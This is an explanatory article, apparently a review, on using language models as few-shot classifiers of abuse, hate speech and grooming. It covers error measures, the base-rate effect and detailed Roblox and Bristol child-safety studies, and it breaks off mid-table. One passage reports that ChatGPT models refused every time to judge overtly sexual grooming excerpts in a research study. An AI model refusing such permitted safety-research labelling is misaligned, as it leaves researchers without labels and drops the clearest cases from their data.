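# Large language models as few-shot classifiers of harmful text: precision, recall and the design of annotation

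## How a language model labels harmful text, and how its errors are counted

In few-shot classification of harmful text, a general-purpose language model sorts messages into harmful and harmless, given only written instructions and a handful of labelled examples. The harm may be abuse, hate speech, threats or grooming, which means building a child's trust in order to sexually abuse them. A large language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Researchers use these models to label chat archives too large for people to read, and platforms use them to help decide which messages to remove. Flagging a message means labelling it as harmful. A false alarm is a harmless message that the model flags, and a miss is a harmful message that it doesn't.

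### From prompt to label

The prompt is the text that the model receives. Most of it is a codebook, the written definitions and rules for what counts as harmful in a given project. Social scientists have written codebooks for human coders for decades and now increasingly write them for models, according to *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026). Any examples come after the codebook, followed by the message or conversation to label. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends keeping the instructions and examples in the system prompt, which stays the same for every item, and putting only the item in the user prompt.

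Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, collected about two million chat messages from Roblox, a gaming platform with many under-age players. They split the chat into conversations of 50 lines, because the same line can be innocent in one exchange and part of grooming in another. Their prompt tells the model to act as a classifier of conversations unsafe for minors and defines four grades, from "Absolutely UNSAFE" to "Absolutely SAFE", with a list of behaviours under each. The model must label unreadable and non-English text safe, and answer in exactly two lines, a decision and a reason. The codebook is fairly detailed, but it lists asking for age, gender, photos or contact details "with suspicious intent" under both unsafe grades, with no rule for choosing between them.

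The model then continues the text. Fang and colleagues compare this step to logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. A language model computes thousands of features from the prompt and turns them into a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The label is whichever continuation the model produces, usually the most probable one, which can still be wrong. The same item can also get different labels on different runs. Setting the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero removes most of this variation but not always all of it.

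A model can label text with a binary answer, a category, a grade or a score. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of hostility on Reddit, the model returns a 0 or a 1 for toxicity and a letter for the target of the attack. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, asked two Claude models a question with four graded answers about online news comments, and separately had them rate comments from 0 to 100. Grades and scores need a cutoff above which an item counts as flagged, and the choice of cutoff can greatly change how many items are flagged. When Kaushik and Hasan tested models against human labels, they counted every grade except "Absolutely SAFE" as unsafe, to miss fewer unsafe items. For their analysis of the full corpus, they counted only "Absolutely UNSAFE". In the same run of one model, the first rule would have flagged about 12,000 of some 36,900 conversations, and the second flagged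 5,208.

Zero-shot prompting gives the model a codebook but no examples. Few-shot prompting adds a handful of labelled examples to the prompt without changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on labelled examples. A guard model is a language model trained specifically to classify text as safe or unsafe. Some guard models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, accept a written policy in the prompt. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever writes that policy defines what counts as harm.

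### Annotation and moderation

Annotation produces labels that are later used to measure how common abuse is, or to test or train a classifier. In moderation, a platform acts on a message by blocking it, suspending its sender or reporting the sender to the authorities. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) divides a platform's work into generating labels, detecting abuse in live content, handling reviews and appeals, and auditing the whole system. Annotation is used mainly for generating labels and auditing, while moderation covers detection, reviews and appeals.

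Moderation usually needs to be faster than annotation. Running a large model on every post is often too slow and too expensive for a big platform, so platforms tend to reserve such models for sarcasm, cultural nuance and other cases that smaller classifiers handle badly, as Kath and colleagues describe. A researcher labelling an archive can leave the model running overnight. Users will notice and may appeal if their accounts are removed by mistake, but a wrong label in a dataset can go unnoticed for years. The researchers in the Roblox study used their model for annotation, as a pre-filter that discarded items judged harmless and passed the rest to people. Nothing it flagged led to action against a player at the time. Roblox's own moderation had already masked some of the text before the researchers recorded it.

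Annotation is moving to language models mainly because human labelling is slow, expensive and inconsistent between annotators. Kath and colleagues add that moderators cannot label examples fast enough to keep up with new slang and coded hate speech. Platforms have similar motives for using language models in moderation. Bernard (2025), in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, lists lower costs and less reliance on contract workers, whom the material can seriously harm. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would use language models for a second opinion on some content, and TikTok said in August that year that it would lay off moderators in favour of AI systems.

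Since 2017 many researchers have measured toxicity with Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that ends on 31 December 2026. It scores short texts from 0 to 1 by how closely they resemble a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make people leave a discussion. At its peak Perspective processed 500 million requests a day, and Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration and explains in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen as AI has advanced. Yue expects researchers to measure toxicity with language models next.

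Language models should improve on Perspective for some purposes. Perspective scored each text in isolation and against Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, whereas a prompt can include a whole conversation and the project's own definition. Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without version numbers, and when researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. This problem may well carry over to language models, because the companies that host them can also change them without notice. Hartmann and colleagues therefore recommend models with downloadable weights and clear versions for new projects. They also want researchers who use a language model to judge toxicity to disclose its settings and system prompt.

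### Counting the errors

Researchers count a model's errors by comparing its labels with reference labels, which are assigned by people. Suppose people label 1,000 messages and find 50 harmful, and a model then flags 100 of the same messages. The prevalence, or the share of all items that are harmful, is 5%.

| | Harmful by reference label | Harmless by reference label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
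| Model flags | 40 (true positives) | 60 (false alarms, or false positives) | 100 |
| Model does not flag | 10 (misses, or false negatives) | 890 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful (40 ÷ 100 = 40%). Recall is the share of harmful messages that the model flags (40 ÷ 50 = 80%). The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless messages that the model flags (60 ÷ 950 = 6.3%). The same 60 false alarms affect both precision and the false-alarm rate, but the two measures are calculated from different totals. Six in ten flags are wrong even though the false-alarm rate is only 6.3%, because harmless messages far outnumber harmful ones.

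F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.40 × 0.80 ÷ (0.40 + 0.80) = 0.53

Swapping the precision and recall values leaves F1 the same. A second model with 80% precision and 40% recall would also score 0.53 on this batch, but with 5 false alarms and 30 misses instead of 60 and 10. That difference would matter a great deal to anyone screening children's chat, and F1 alone doesn't show it.

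Accuracy is the share of all items that the model labels correctly: (40 + 890) ÷ 1,000, or 93%. It is the most intuitive of the measures and, for rare harms, the most misleading. A program that labels every message harmless, without any analysis at all, is right about 950 of the 1,000. Its accuracy is 95%, two points better than the model's, and its recall is zero. (It has no precision, since it flags nothing.)

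Accuracy can be misleading when most conversations are safe. Kaushik and Hasan's reference set held 1,680 safe and 287 unsafe conversations, so labelling all of them safe would have been 85.4% accurate. They tested four models with downloadable weights, each with and without examples in the prompt, and none did as well. The most accurate, Microsoft's Phi-4 with examples, scored 80.7% and missed more than half of the unsafe conversations.

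Cohen's kappa measures how much two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. It takes the share of items on which they agree and subtracts the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, at their own usual rates. It then divides the result by the largest possible gain over chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the invented batch, the model and the reference labels agree on 93% of messages. Chance would give 86%, so the model gains 7 of a possible 14 percentage points and kappa is 0.50. The program that labels everything harmless has a kappa of 0. Fang and colleagues suggest reporting kappa together with precision and recall for each class, since no single figure fully describes the quality of a set of labels.

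All of these measures are calculated as if the reference labels were correct. If an annotator overlooked a threat and the model flagged it, the flag counts as a false alarm. The figures also depend on the unit being labelled. A flag on a 50-line conversation may rest on one line, so precision for conversations is not comparable with precision for single messages.

### What each error costs in child-safety work

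A miss in moderation can leave a child in contact with an abuser. In one exchange that Roblox's filter left largely visible, the conversation went from one player wanting to see another to a request for an address and a proposal to meet that day. Requests to continue on another app look even more ordinary, but they take the child away from any moderation on the first platform. Kaushik and Hasan cite the case of a 15-year-old boy who took his own life in 2024 after his conversations moved to Discord and turned into severe coercion. In annotation, misses lead to an undercount of harmful text. The researchers treat their results as a lower bound on unsafe chat because their chosen model missed more than a quarter of the unsafe conversations in testing.

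False alarms harm the people who are wrongly flagged. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that more than 500 users contacted the BBC about suspended Meta accounts, and that Meta had wrongly accused many of those suspended of breaking its rules on child sexual abuse.

False alarms also take up investigators' time. In 2025, Amazon sent over one million reports of suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US body that receives such reports. Human review confirmed 4,376 of them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire* (2026), so precision was about 0.4%. Meta (2026), in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, acknowledged that a surge in its reports of online enticement had made triage harder for police. Officers told a New Mexico court that unhelpful alerts from Meta's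 AI were draining resources from ongoing cases, according to Digital Watch's *Meta AI flood of unusable abuse tips overwhelms US investigators*. Some unhelpful reports describe real abuse but lack the information that police need to act, so not all of them are false alarms. These cases come from platforms' wider detection systems, so they show how false alarms burden investigators but provide little evidence of how often a few-shot prompt would produce them.

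False alarms in annotation corrupt the data. Developers of language models have used Perspective to remove toxic text from training corpora. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective over-flags African-American English and LGBTQIA+ content, so this filtering removes a disproportionate share of both. False alarms can also distort research findings. Yue found that Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged harmless comments far more often when they contained the word "you". Replies deep in a thread address someone more often than opening comments do, so conversations appeared to grow more toxic with depth when the model labelled them, but very slightly less toxic when human raters did.

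## Why precision falls when harmful messages are rare

When harmful messages become rarer, precision falls even if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same. The model has fewer harmful messages to find and more harmless ones to flag by mistake, so false alarms make up a larger share of its flags.

### The formula

In a batch of N messages, a model makes N × prevalence × recall correct flags and raises N × (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate false alarms. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives precision, and N cancels out:

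precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

For the invented batch of 1,000 messages in the previous section, this gives (0.80 × 0.05) ÷ (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.063 × 0.95), or 40%, the same as before.

The table below applies the formula to two pairs of error rates. The Roblox rates come from Kaushik and Hasan's test of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with examples in the prompt. The false-alarm rate is calculated from the precision, recall and class sizes they published. The YouTube rates come from Muminovic's test of Claude 3 Opus on comments, reported in *Moderating Harm* (2025), with no examples in the prompt.

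| Prevalence | Precision at the Roblox rates (recall 71%, false-alarm rate 26%) | Precision at the YouTube rates (recall 72%, false-alarm rate 2.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 97% |
| 14.6% (as in the Roblox test) | 32% | 85% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |

If 1% of 100,000 messages were harmful, the YouTube rates would produce 720 correct flags and about 2,200 false alarms, while the Roblox rates would produce 710 correct flags and about 25,700 false alarms. Both models are older than the best models of late 2026, which may well make fewer errors, but the same calculation applies to any model.

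At low prevalence, cutting the false-alarm rate raises precision far more than raising recall does. Take the YouTube rates at 1% prevalence, where precision is 25%. If the model found every harmful message, precision would rise only to 31%. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 40%, and cutting that rate to a tenth would raise it to 77%. The reason is clearer in another form of the same formula:

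correct flags per false alarm = (recall ÷ false-alarm rate) × (prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence))

Recall of 72% can rise by a factor of 1.4 at most, while the false-alarm rate can in principle fall by any factor. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, sets a minimum standard for the ratio of recall to the false-alarm rate. For at least half of all flags to be right at 1% prevalence, this ratio must be at least 99. It is 33 at the YouTube rates and less than three at the Roblox rates.

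When 0.1% of views go to violating content, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the apparent violations false. For this reason, Pinterest's staff write prompts to minimise false alarms while keeping recall above a set minimum, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*.

The effect appears in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, where von Cossel (2026) asked models whether social media posts amounted to criminal incitement to hatred under German law. With a one-line instruction, GPT-4o reached 91% recall but only 37% precision. The published figures imply that about 9% of the posts were illegal and that the model wrongly flagged about 16% of the legal ones. Von Cossel then split the offence into its legal elements, asked the model a separate yes-or-no question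 about each, and combined the answers by fixed logical rules. Recall fell to 84%, but precision rose to 83%, and the implied false-alarm rate fell to about 2%. With GPT-5 mini, however, the same method reduced recall from 97% to 14%.

### The argument for expecting low precision

The case for expecting mostly wrong flags on real chat has three premises:

1. Harm is rare in the text that the model labels.
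2. The model's false-alarm rate is well above zero.
3. The false-alarm rate from a test carries over to real traffic.

If all three premises are true, low precision follows from the formula. Whether a false-alarm rate counts as "well above zero" depends on the prevalence, since most flags are wrong whenever that rate is higher than about recall × prevalence. Each premise is true in some settings and false in others.

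### How rare harm is

Most random samples of public text contain little abuse. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, had people label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in September 2022. The share that was hateful averaged 0.7% and ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. The original collectors captured the tweets ten minutes after posting, so Twitter had little time to remove any. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, found personal attacks in 0.9% of a random sample of comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages.

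Broader definitions give higher figures. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimates that 6.25% of unmoderated Reddit comments in 2016, and 4.28% in 2020, broke norms that most Reddit communities share. Platforms' own figures are lower, partly because they count views of content that moderation has not removed. Meta's *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021) put bullying and harassment at 0.14–0.15% of Facebook views, counting only cases that reviewers can recognise without a report from the target. By early 2025 Meta's figure was 0.07–0.08%, according to The Hans India's *Meta's Policy Shift Sparks Surge in Harmful Content Across Facebook*.

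There is less evidence for children's chat. In Kaushik and Hasan's random sample, 14.6% of English conversations were unsafe. This rate is higher than the other figures, but it is measured per 50-line conversation. If every unsafe conversation contained exactly one unsafe line, only about 0.3% of lines would be unsafe. Roblox's filter had already masked text in 4.3% of lines across the full corpus, so the rate before filtering must have been higher, although some of the masked text was probably harmless.

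Grooming is only part of that unsafe chat, and no one seems to have published a measurement of how common it is in unfiltered chat. Roblox (2025) handles an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day. In the first half of 2025, its grooming detector, Sentinel, contributed to about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation, or roughly one for every 900 million messages. This ratio can't be read as prevalence, because one report can cover many messages and nobody knows how many cases Sentinel missed. Still, it suggests that grooming could be far rarer than the 0.1% in the last row of the table.

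Harm is much more common in text that someone has already selected. Wulczyn and colleagues also labelled comments that users had made around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks, and 16.9% of those were attacks. At the YouTube error rates, precision would be 87% on this selected sample, compared with 23% on the random one. Precision is probably also higher in queues built from user reports or keyword searches. A model may therefore have good precision when a moderator uses it only to sort reported messages, even if it would be nearly useless on the full stream.

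Selection has two drawbacks. Text from quarrels and reported accounts is likely to contain more harsh but permissible language, so the false-alarm rate may rise along with the prevalence. Harmful messages outside the queue also never reach the model. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) warns that labelling only tweets with known hate words inflates the prevalence of hate in a dataset and excludes hate expressed in other words.

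### How low the false-alarm rate can go

In published tests, general-purpose models have had false-alarm rates from about 2% to well over 20%. On one set of YouTube comments, Claude 3 Opus flagged 2.2% of the harmless comments, GPT-4.1 flagged 3.8% and Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged 9.5%. All of these rates are too high for good precision when only 1% of messages are harmful.

Classifiers trained for a narrow task can do better. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) describes a spam filter built on BERT, a small language model, that has a false-alarm rate of 0.82%. When 5% of messages are spam, 86% of the messages it flags are spam. If only 0.1% of messages were spam, the same error rates would give a precision of about 11%.

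Meta's moderation shows that precision can be high even when harmful content is rare. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives an average precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. At the time, adult nudity made up 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook, and violent and graphic content made up 0.20–0.21%. Precision can stay high at such low prevalence if very few harmless posts are removed. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, about one removal in ten was a mistake, but mistaken removals made up less than one in 1,000 of all items posted, so the false-alarm rate was around 0.1% or lower.

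Meta's figures show that low precision isn't inevitable, but a single prompt shouldn't be expected to match them, because they describe Meta's enforcement as a whole, which combines many systems with human review. High precision is also easier to reach for a platform that acts only on clear cases, and the precision figure doesn't measure how much harmful content stays up as a result.

### Whether test results carry over to real traffic

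A false-alarm rate is an average over many kinds of harmless text. Dobi and colleagues report that most false alarms at Pinterest are items close to the policy line, and something similar probably holds elsewhere. Suppose a model flags 20% of borderline harmless messages and 0.1% of ordinary ones. Its false-alarm rate is about 10% on a test set where half of the harmless messages are borderline, and about 0.5% on traffic where 2% of them are. The test therefore overstates the false-alarm rate on that traffic about twentyfold.

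Many test sets contain unusually difficult harmless items. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (An, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) uses a grooming dataset whose harmless conversations include sexual chat between consenting adults, which closely resembles grooming. Muminovic kept only videos on which more than 20% of comments in a pilot sample were abusive, so even the harmless comments came from heated discussions. The difference in false alarms between hard and ordinary harmless items can be large in other fields too. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector flagged 39% of the hard harmless cases and 12% of the ordinary ones.

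*Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (Fuchs, Rupp and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model can flag few messages in ordinary chat. The study ran Phi-4 without examples on most of a corpus of 20 million messages from the streaming platform Twitch, after setting aside bot messages and common harmless ones such as "hi" and "gg". The model flagged 2.4% of the corpus. Even if every flag had been wrong, the false-alarm rate could not have been much above 2.4%. In the Roblox test, the same model with examples flagged about 13% of safe conversations. Some of that difference arises because the Roblox test labelled 50 lines at a time instead of one message.

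The share of false alarms among the roughly 470,000 Twitch flags is unknown. Fuchs and colleagues had three people check 100 messages, half of them toxic and half not. The checkers agreed with the model moderately (an average kappa of 0.53), about as much as they agreed with each other. Fuchs and colleagues also report an F1 of 94.5% on a separate benchmark. Neither result can establish the share of false alarms on Twitch, because the sample was small and evenly split and the benchmark came from elsewhere.

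Real traffic can also be harder to classify than test data. Tonneau and colleagues scored hate-speech detectors on three kinds of data by average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. The mean score was 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of purpose-written test cases, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on random tweets. Part of this fall is due to prevalence, since a detector that guesses at random has an average precision about equal to the prevalence. The detectors also confused offensive tweets with hateful ones. Offensive but non-hateful tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, and they made up 32% of the 50 tweets that the best detector for each language or country rated most hateful. The best detector could not get both precision and recall above 50% in any of the 12 samples. The language models tested were small ones from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and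 Aya 23 8B, so the scores are a poor guide to current models, but offensive posts will still outnumber hateful ones.

New slang or a new group of users can also raise the false-alarm rate. Roblox built Sentinel's reference set of normal chat from its own users' messages instead of generic text so that the system would learn the platform's slang and produce fewer false alarms. Error rates can change even on a single platform. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in Meta's enforcement, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Reference labels can shift too. In the same quarter, the prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise because Meta had changed how it trained reviewers.

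A false-alarm rate measured on a benchmark is therefore only a rough guide to the rate on real traffic, which may be higher or lower. Researchers can estimate the rate for their own data by having people label a random sample of it.

### Comparing results from different datasets

Precision and F1 aren't comparable across datasets with different prevalence. At the Roblox error rates, F1 on a balanced dataset would be 0.72. At the YouTube rates, F1 on a dataset with 1% prevalence would be 0.37. Anyone who saw only these two scores would pick the first model, although it flags harmless text 12 times as often and finds no more of the harmful text.

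The same problem arises within a single study. An and colleagues' test set has 69 grooming chats and 11,733 normal ones. Because this imbalance lowered precision, they added a second version with only 690 normal chats. A detector that found all 69 grooming chats and flagged 1% of normal ones would raise about 117 false alarms on the full set and 7 on the reduced one, so its precision would be 37% on the first and 91% on the second. Neither figure predicts its precision on a platform, because both ratios of grooming to normal chats come from how the dataset was built, not from a platform's traffic.

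The share of items that a model flags is even less informative on its own. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), the open-weight model Zephyr flagged 43.0% of a set of tweets as hateful, which was exactly the true share. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones, but these errors cancelled out in the total. With the same error rates on a set where 1% of tweets were hateful, Zephyr would flag 24% of the tweets.

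A paper should report recall, the false-alarm rate, the prevalence in its test set, and the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. It should also explain how the harmless items were chosen. Readers can then calculate the precision to expect at their own prevalence. Muminovic prints all four counts, and von Cossel publishes them for every model and method.

The counts also determine how uncertain each rate is. Muminovic's 2.2% false-alarm rate comes from 83 false alarms among 3,746 harmless comments, so the true rate could plausibly be between 1.8% and 2.7%. At 1% prevalence, precision would then be between 21% and 29%. Recall is harder to measure on random samples because they contain so few harmful messages. The Kenyan sample in *HateDay* had only 31 hateful tweets out of 20,000. Measuring a very low false-alarm rate also requires a large sample. A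 model that flags none of 1,000 harmless messages could still have a true false-alarm rate of 0.3%. At that rate, with 72% recall and 0.1% prevalence, about four in five of its flags would be wrong.

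## Tests on grooming and children's chat

The most direct evidence on children's chat comes from the Roblox study that Kaushik, Hasan, Brown and Rahaman published in May 2026. Other tests of grooming detection use either only a few conversations or chats in which adults posed as children.

### The Roblox test

Roblox gives researchers no way to download its chat, so Kaushik and colleagues recorded 336 hours of on-screen chat in 2024 and 2025. They used public servers of four popular games (Adopt Me!, Berry Avenue RP, Brookhaven RP and Royale High) and recorded each game's settings for ages nine and over and ages 13 and over. Text-recognition software turned the video into 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. When the researchers checked its output against two hours of chat they had typed out by hand, the software had recovered 92% of the lines, with an average similarity of 97%. They then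 replaced usernames with codes and cut the chat into 38,856 conversations of 50 lines.

These "conversations" can contain several exchanges at once, because the chat window shows messages from everyone on a server, which holds between 15 and 48 players in these games.

Two annotators with some background in online risks to young people labelled a random sample of 2,000 conversations and settled their disagreements by discussion. They excluded 33 conversations that were not in English. Of the remaining 1,967, they labelled 1,680 safe and 287 unsafe. Kaushik and colleagues don't report how often the two agreed before discussion, so it is hard to know how reliable the reference labels are.

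The researchers tested four models that they could run on their own machines: Mistral 7B, Llama 4, Phi-4 and gpt-oss-120b. This kept children's messages away from outside companies but ruled out the strongest models, which run only on servers their developers control. The table shows the results with examples in the prompt. The study gives only percentages, but the counts can be calculated from them. Multiplying recall by 287 gives the number of correct flags, and dividing that number by precision gives the total number of flags.

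| Model | Correct flags | Misses | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 205 | 82 | 437 | 71.4% | 31.9% | 44.1% |
| Phi-4 | 121 | 166 | 220 | 42.2% | 35.5% | 38.5% |
| Llama 4 | 171 | 116 | 586 | 59.6% | 22.6% | 32.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 248 | 39 | 1,083 | 86.4% | 18.6% | 30.7% |

Kaushik and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b, which had the highest F1. About two-thirds of its flags were wrong, and it missed more than a quarter of the unsafe conversations. Given the sample sizes, its true recall could plausibly be between 66% and 77%, and its true precision between 28% and 36%.

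All four models were less accurate than a program that labels every conversation safe, which would score 85.4%. A program that labels every conversation unsafe would have an F1 of 25.5%, only five points below Mistral's. Mistral itself labelled about two-thirds of the conversations unsafe.

Still, gpt-oss-120b was somewhat useful as a pre-filter. It flagged a third of the conversations, and reading only those would find 71% of the unsafe ones. About 32% of the flagged conversations were unsafe, compared with 14.6% of the whole sample, so a reader would find unsafe conversations a little over twice as often as by reading at random. However, about one in 16 of the conversations it passed as safe was unsafe, which is a poor result for a platform that wants to stop checking them.

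Some of the published figures conflict. Precision is 31.39% in the text but 31.93% in the results table. Only the second figure produces the published F1 of 44.13%, so the first is probably a typing error. The text also once gives recall as 72.4% instead of 71.43%. The published accuracy of 74.04% fits about 1,999 conversations, not 1,967, which suggests that the scoring included nearly all of the non-English conversations and counted them as safe. None of this changes the results much. Including the extra conversations would lower the false-alarm rate from 26% to 25.5%.

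### How the design affected the scores

The scoring rule probably added to the false alarms. Kaushik and colleagues counted even "Possibly SAFE" as unsafe, although their prompt defines that grade as ambiguous but likely harmless and lists casual joking as an example. A model that followed the prompt exactly and graded a joke "Possibly SAFE" would therefore raise a false alarm. When gpt-oss-120b labelled the rest of the corpus, 6,815 of the 12,023 conversations that this rule would flag had one of the two middle grades. Kaushik and colleagues did not publish the test results by grade, so readers cannot work out how many of the 437 false alarms arose this way.

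The prompt also contains some odd definitions. It lists mild profanity "without harmful context" under "Absolutely UNSAFE", the most severe grade, but a later instruction is to focus on intent and not on isolated words. A model can't follow both when a player writes "damn". The same grade covers any talk about being gay or lesbian, so a child's mention of a gay relative would count as unsafe. Mild flirting appears under two grades. If the annotators used more sensible definitions, a model could lose points by following the prompt.

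A deeper problem is that the grades mix severity with certainty. Under this prompt, a mild swear word gets the top grade because it is certain, even though it is trivial. A hint of grooming is serious but uncertain, so it gets "Possibly UNSAFE". Because the researchers analysed only the top grade in the full corpus, they kept the swearing and dropped the possible grooming. Separate questions about severity and certainty would have avoided this.

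Two other choices may have inflated the scores. Kaushik and colleagues picked the examples for the prompt by studying the models' errors on the labelled conversations, then scored the new prompt on the same conversations. They also used those conversations to choose the best of eight combinations of model and prompt. A fair test would need conversations that were not used for either choice.

Roblox's filter probably lowered recall. It had already masked some of the most explicit text, which likely made unsafe conversations harder to recognise than they would be in unfiltered chat. Recall might be higher on a platform that ran the same model before filtering, although nobody has tested this.

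### What people found in the flagged conversations

After the model had labelled the corpus, Kaushik and colleagues read a selection of the 5,208 conversations that it had graded "Absolutely UNSAFE". They first sorted these into nine categories using keywords from the model's explanations, and one conversation could fall into several. In each round they read one random conversation from every game and age group within a category. They stopped after five rounds in a row with no new kind of violation. In total they judged 440 conversations, confirming 322 as unsafe and rejecting the model's label for the other 118.

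| Category | Confirmed | Rejected | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to another platform | 37 | 3 | 93% |
| Bullying and harassment | 51 | 9 | 85% |
| Requests for personal information | 17 | 3 | 85% |
| Threats and violence | 49 | 11 | 82% |
| Profanity | 32 | 8 | 80% |
| Hate speech | 29 | 11 | 73% |
| Self-harm | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| Grooming | 54 | 26 | 68% |
| Sexual content | 39 | 41 | 49% |

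The overall share of 73% cannot be read as the model's precision because the sample was not random. The researchers read almost all of the 40 conversations about moving to another platform, but only 60 of the 1,350 in the bullying category. They gave each game equal weight, even though Brookhaven RP supplied 44% of the messages and Royale High only 16%. They also decided when to stop reading based on what they had found. They knew that the model had flagged every conversation they read, which may have inclined them to agree that it was unsafe. A blind check would have mixed in some conversations that the model had passed.

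Weighting the categories by size leaves the figure at about 73%. The other problems can't be corrected from the published data, but the earlier test offers a rough check. If precision on the rest of the corpus was 32%, as in the test, about 3,840 of the 12,023 conversations outside "Absolutely SAFE" were unsafe. If 73% of the top grade was also correct, that grade would account for about 3,810 of them, leaving only about 30 among the 6,815 conversations with middle grades. Sampling error could raise that to a few hundred, which is still surprisingly few given that the prompt puts possible grooming in a middle grade. Either the middle grades contained almost no harm or, as seems more likely, the readers were more willing than the original annotators to call a conversation unsafe.

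The differences between categories are more informative than the total. The readers rejected more than half of the conversations flagged for sexual content, perhaps because the prompt gives the top grade to mild flirting and any mention of sexuality. They also rejected about a third of the grooming flags, even though the model had graded these as certain.

Kaushik and colleagues could not verify anyone's age, so a confirmed grooming flag doesn't establish that an adult was grooming a child. They identified grooming from patterns in the text, such as questions about age or requests to talk on another app, and children ask each other such things too. The 54 confirmed conversations are therefore the ones that people agreed looked like grooming, and the number of offenders among them is unknown.

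The number of conversations that people confirmed as unsafe is a reasonable lower bound on unsafe chat, unlike the raw count of 5,208, which includes false alarms and misses some of the harm.

### Two earlier studies from Bristol

In 2024, two researchers at the University of Bristol published two studies in which they asked general-purpose models about grooming without giving any examples. The models are now several generations old, so the studies are mainly of historical interest, but they describe kinds of error that anyone testing a newer model should look for.

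In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Prosser and Edwards (2024) wrote 100 prompts and gave each one ten times to ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, PaLM 2, Claude 2, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, collecting 6,000 answers in total. About a third of the prompts asked whether a child in a conversation was at risk of online grooming, and the rest asked for safety advice. The conversations were eight excerpts from Perverted Justice, a US group whose adult volunteers posed as children online. In every case the other person was an adult whom a court later convicted, so the study could reveal misses but not false alarms. The prompts also told the models that one person was an adult and the other a child, which a platform often doesn't know.

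The researchers scored each answer from +2, for identifying grooming with good evidence, to −2, for denying it with harmful reasoning. They concluded that no model was clearly suitable for preventing grooming. Both versions of ChatGPT refused every time they were asked to judge the four excerpts with overtly sexual content, which were the clearest cases. The models sometimes missed the risk in milder excerpts. Mistral averaged −1.5 on one flirtatious excerpt when asked about it as an outside observer. Llama 2 and Mistral could find grooming in one run and deny it in the next, and sometimes listed warning signs before concluding that there were none.

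Models made fewer mistakes when Prosser and Edwards replaced the transcript with a short description of what had happened. This suggests that much of the difficulty was in following the chat, including who had said what. The models gave worse answers when the question appeared to come from the child.

Refusals are a problem in annotation because a refusal doesn't label an item as either harmful or harmless. If researchers drop refused items, or let the software record them as harmless, the most explicit cases can disappear from the data. Researchers need to count refusals separately and have people label the refused items.

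In *Not Everything Is Online Grooming* (2024), Prosser and Edwards tested for the opposite error, finding grooming where there is none. They used eight conversations without grooming, four between adults and four between people under 18. In each group, two conversations were ordinary chat and two were sexually explicit. The models were the same except that Gemini replaced PaLM 2 and Claude 3 Opus replaced Claude 2. The models gave 3,840 answers, half judging risk and half giving advice.

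The researchers used two prompts, one asking whether a participant was "at risk" and the other whether the participant was "at risk of online grooming". This time a score of +2 meant that the model found no grooming risk and analysed the conversation well, and −2 that it definitely found grooming and gave harmful reasoning. Naming grooming in the prompt lowered the scores. The table averages the published scores over both participants, leaving out the two explicit conversations between minors.

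| Model | Asked about risk in general | Asked about online grooming |
|---|---|---|
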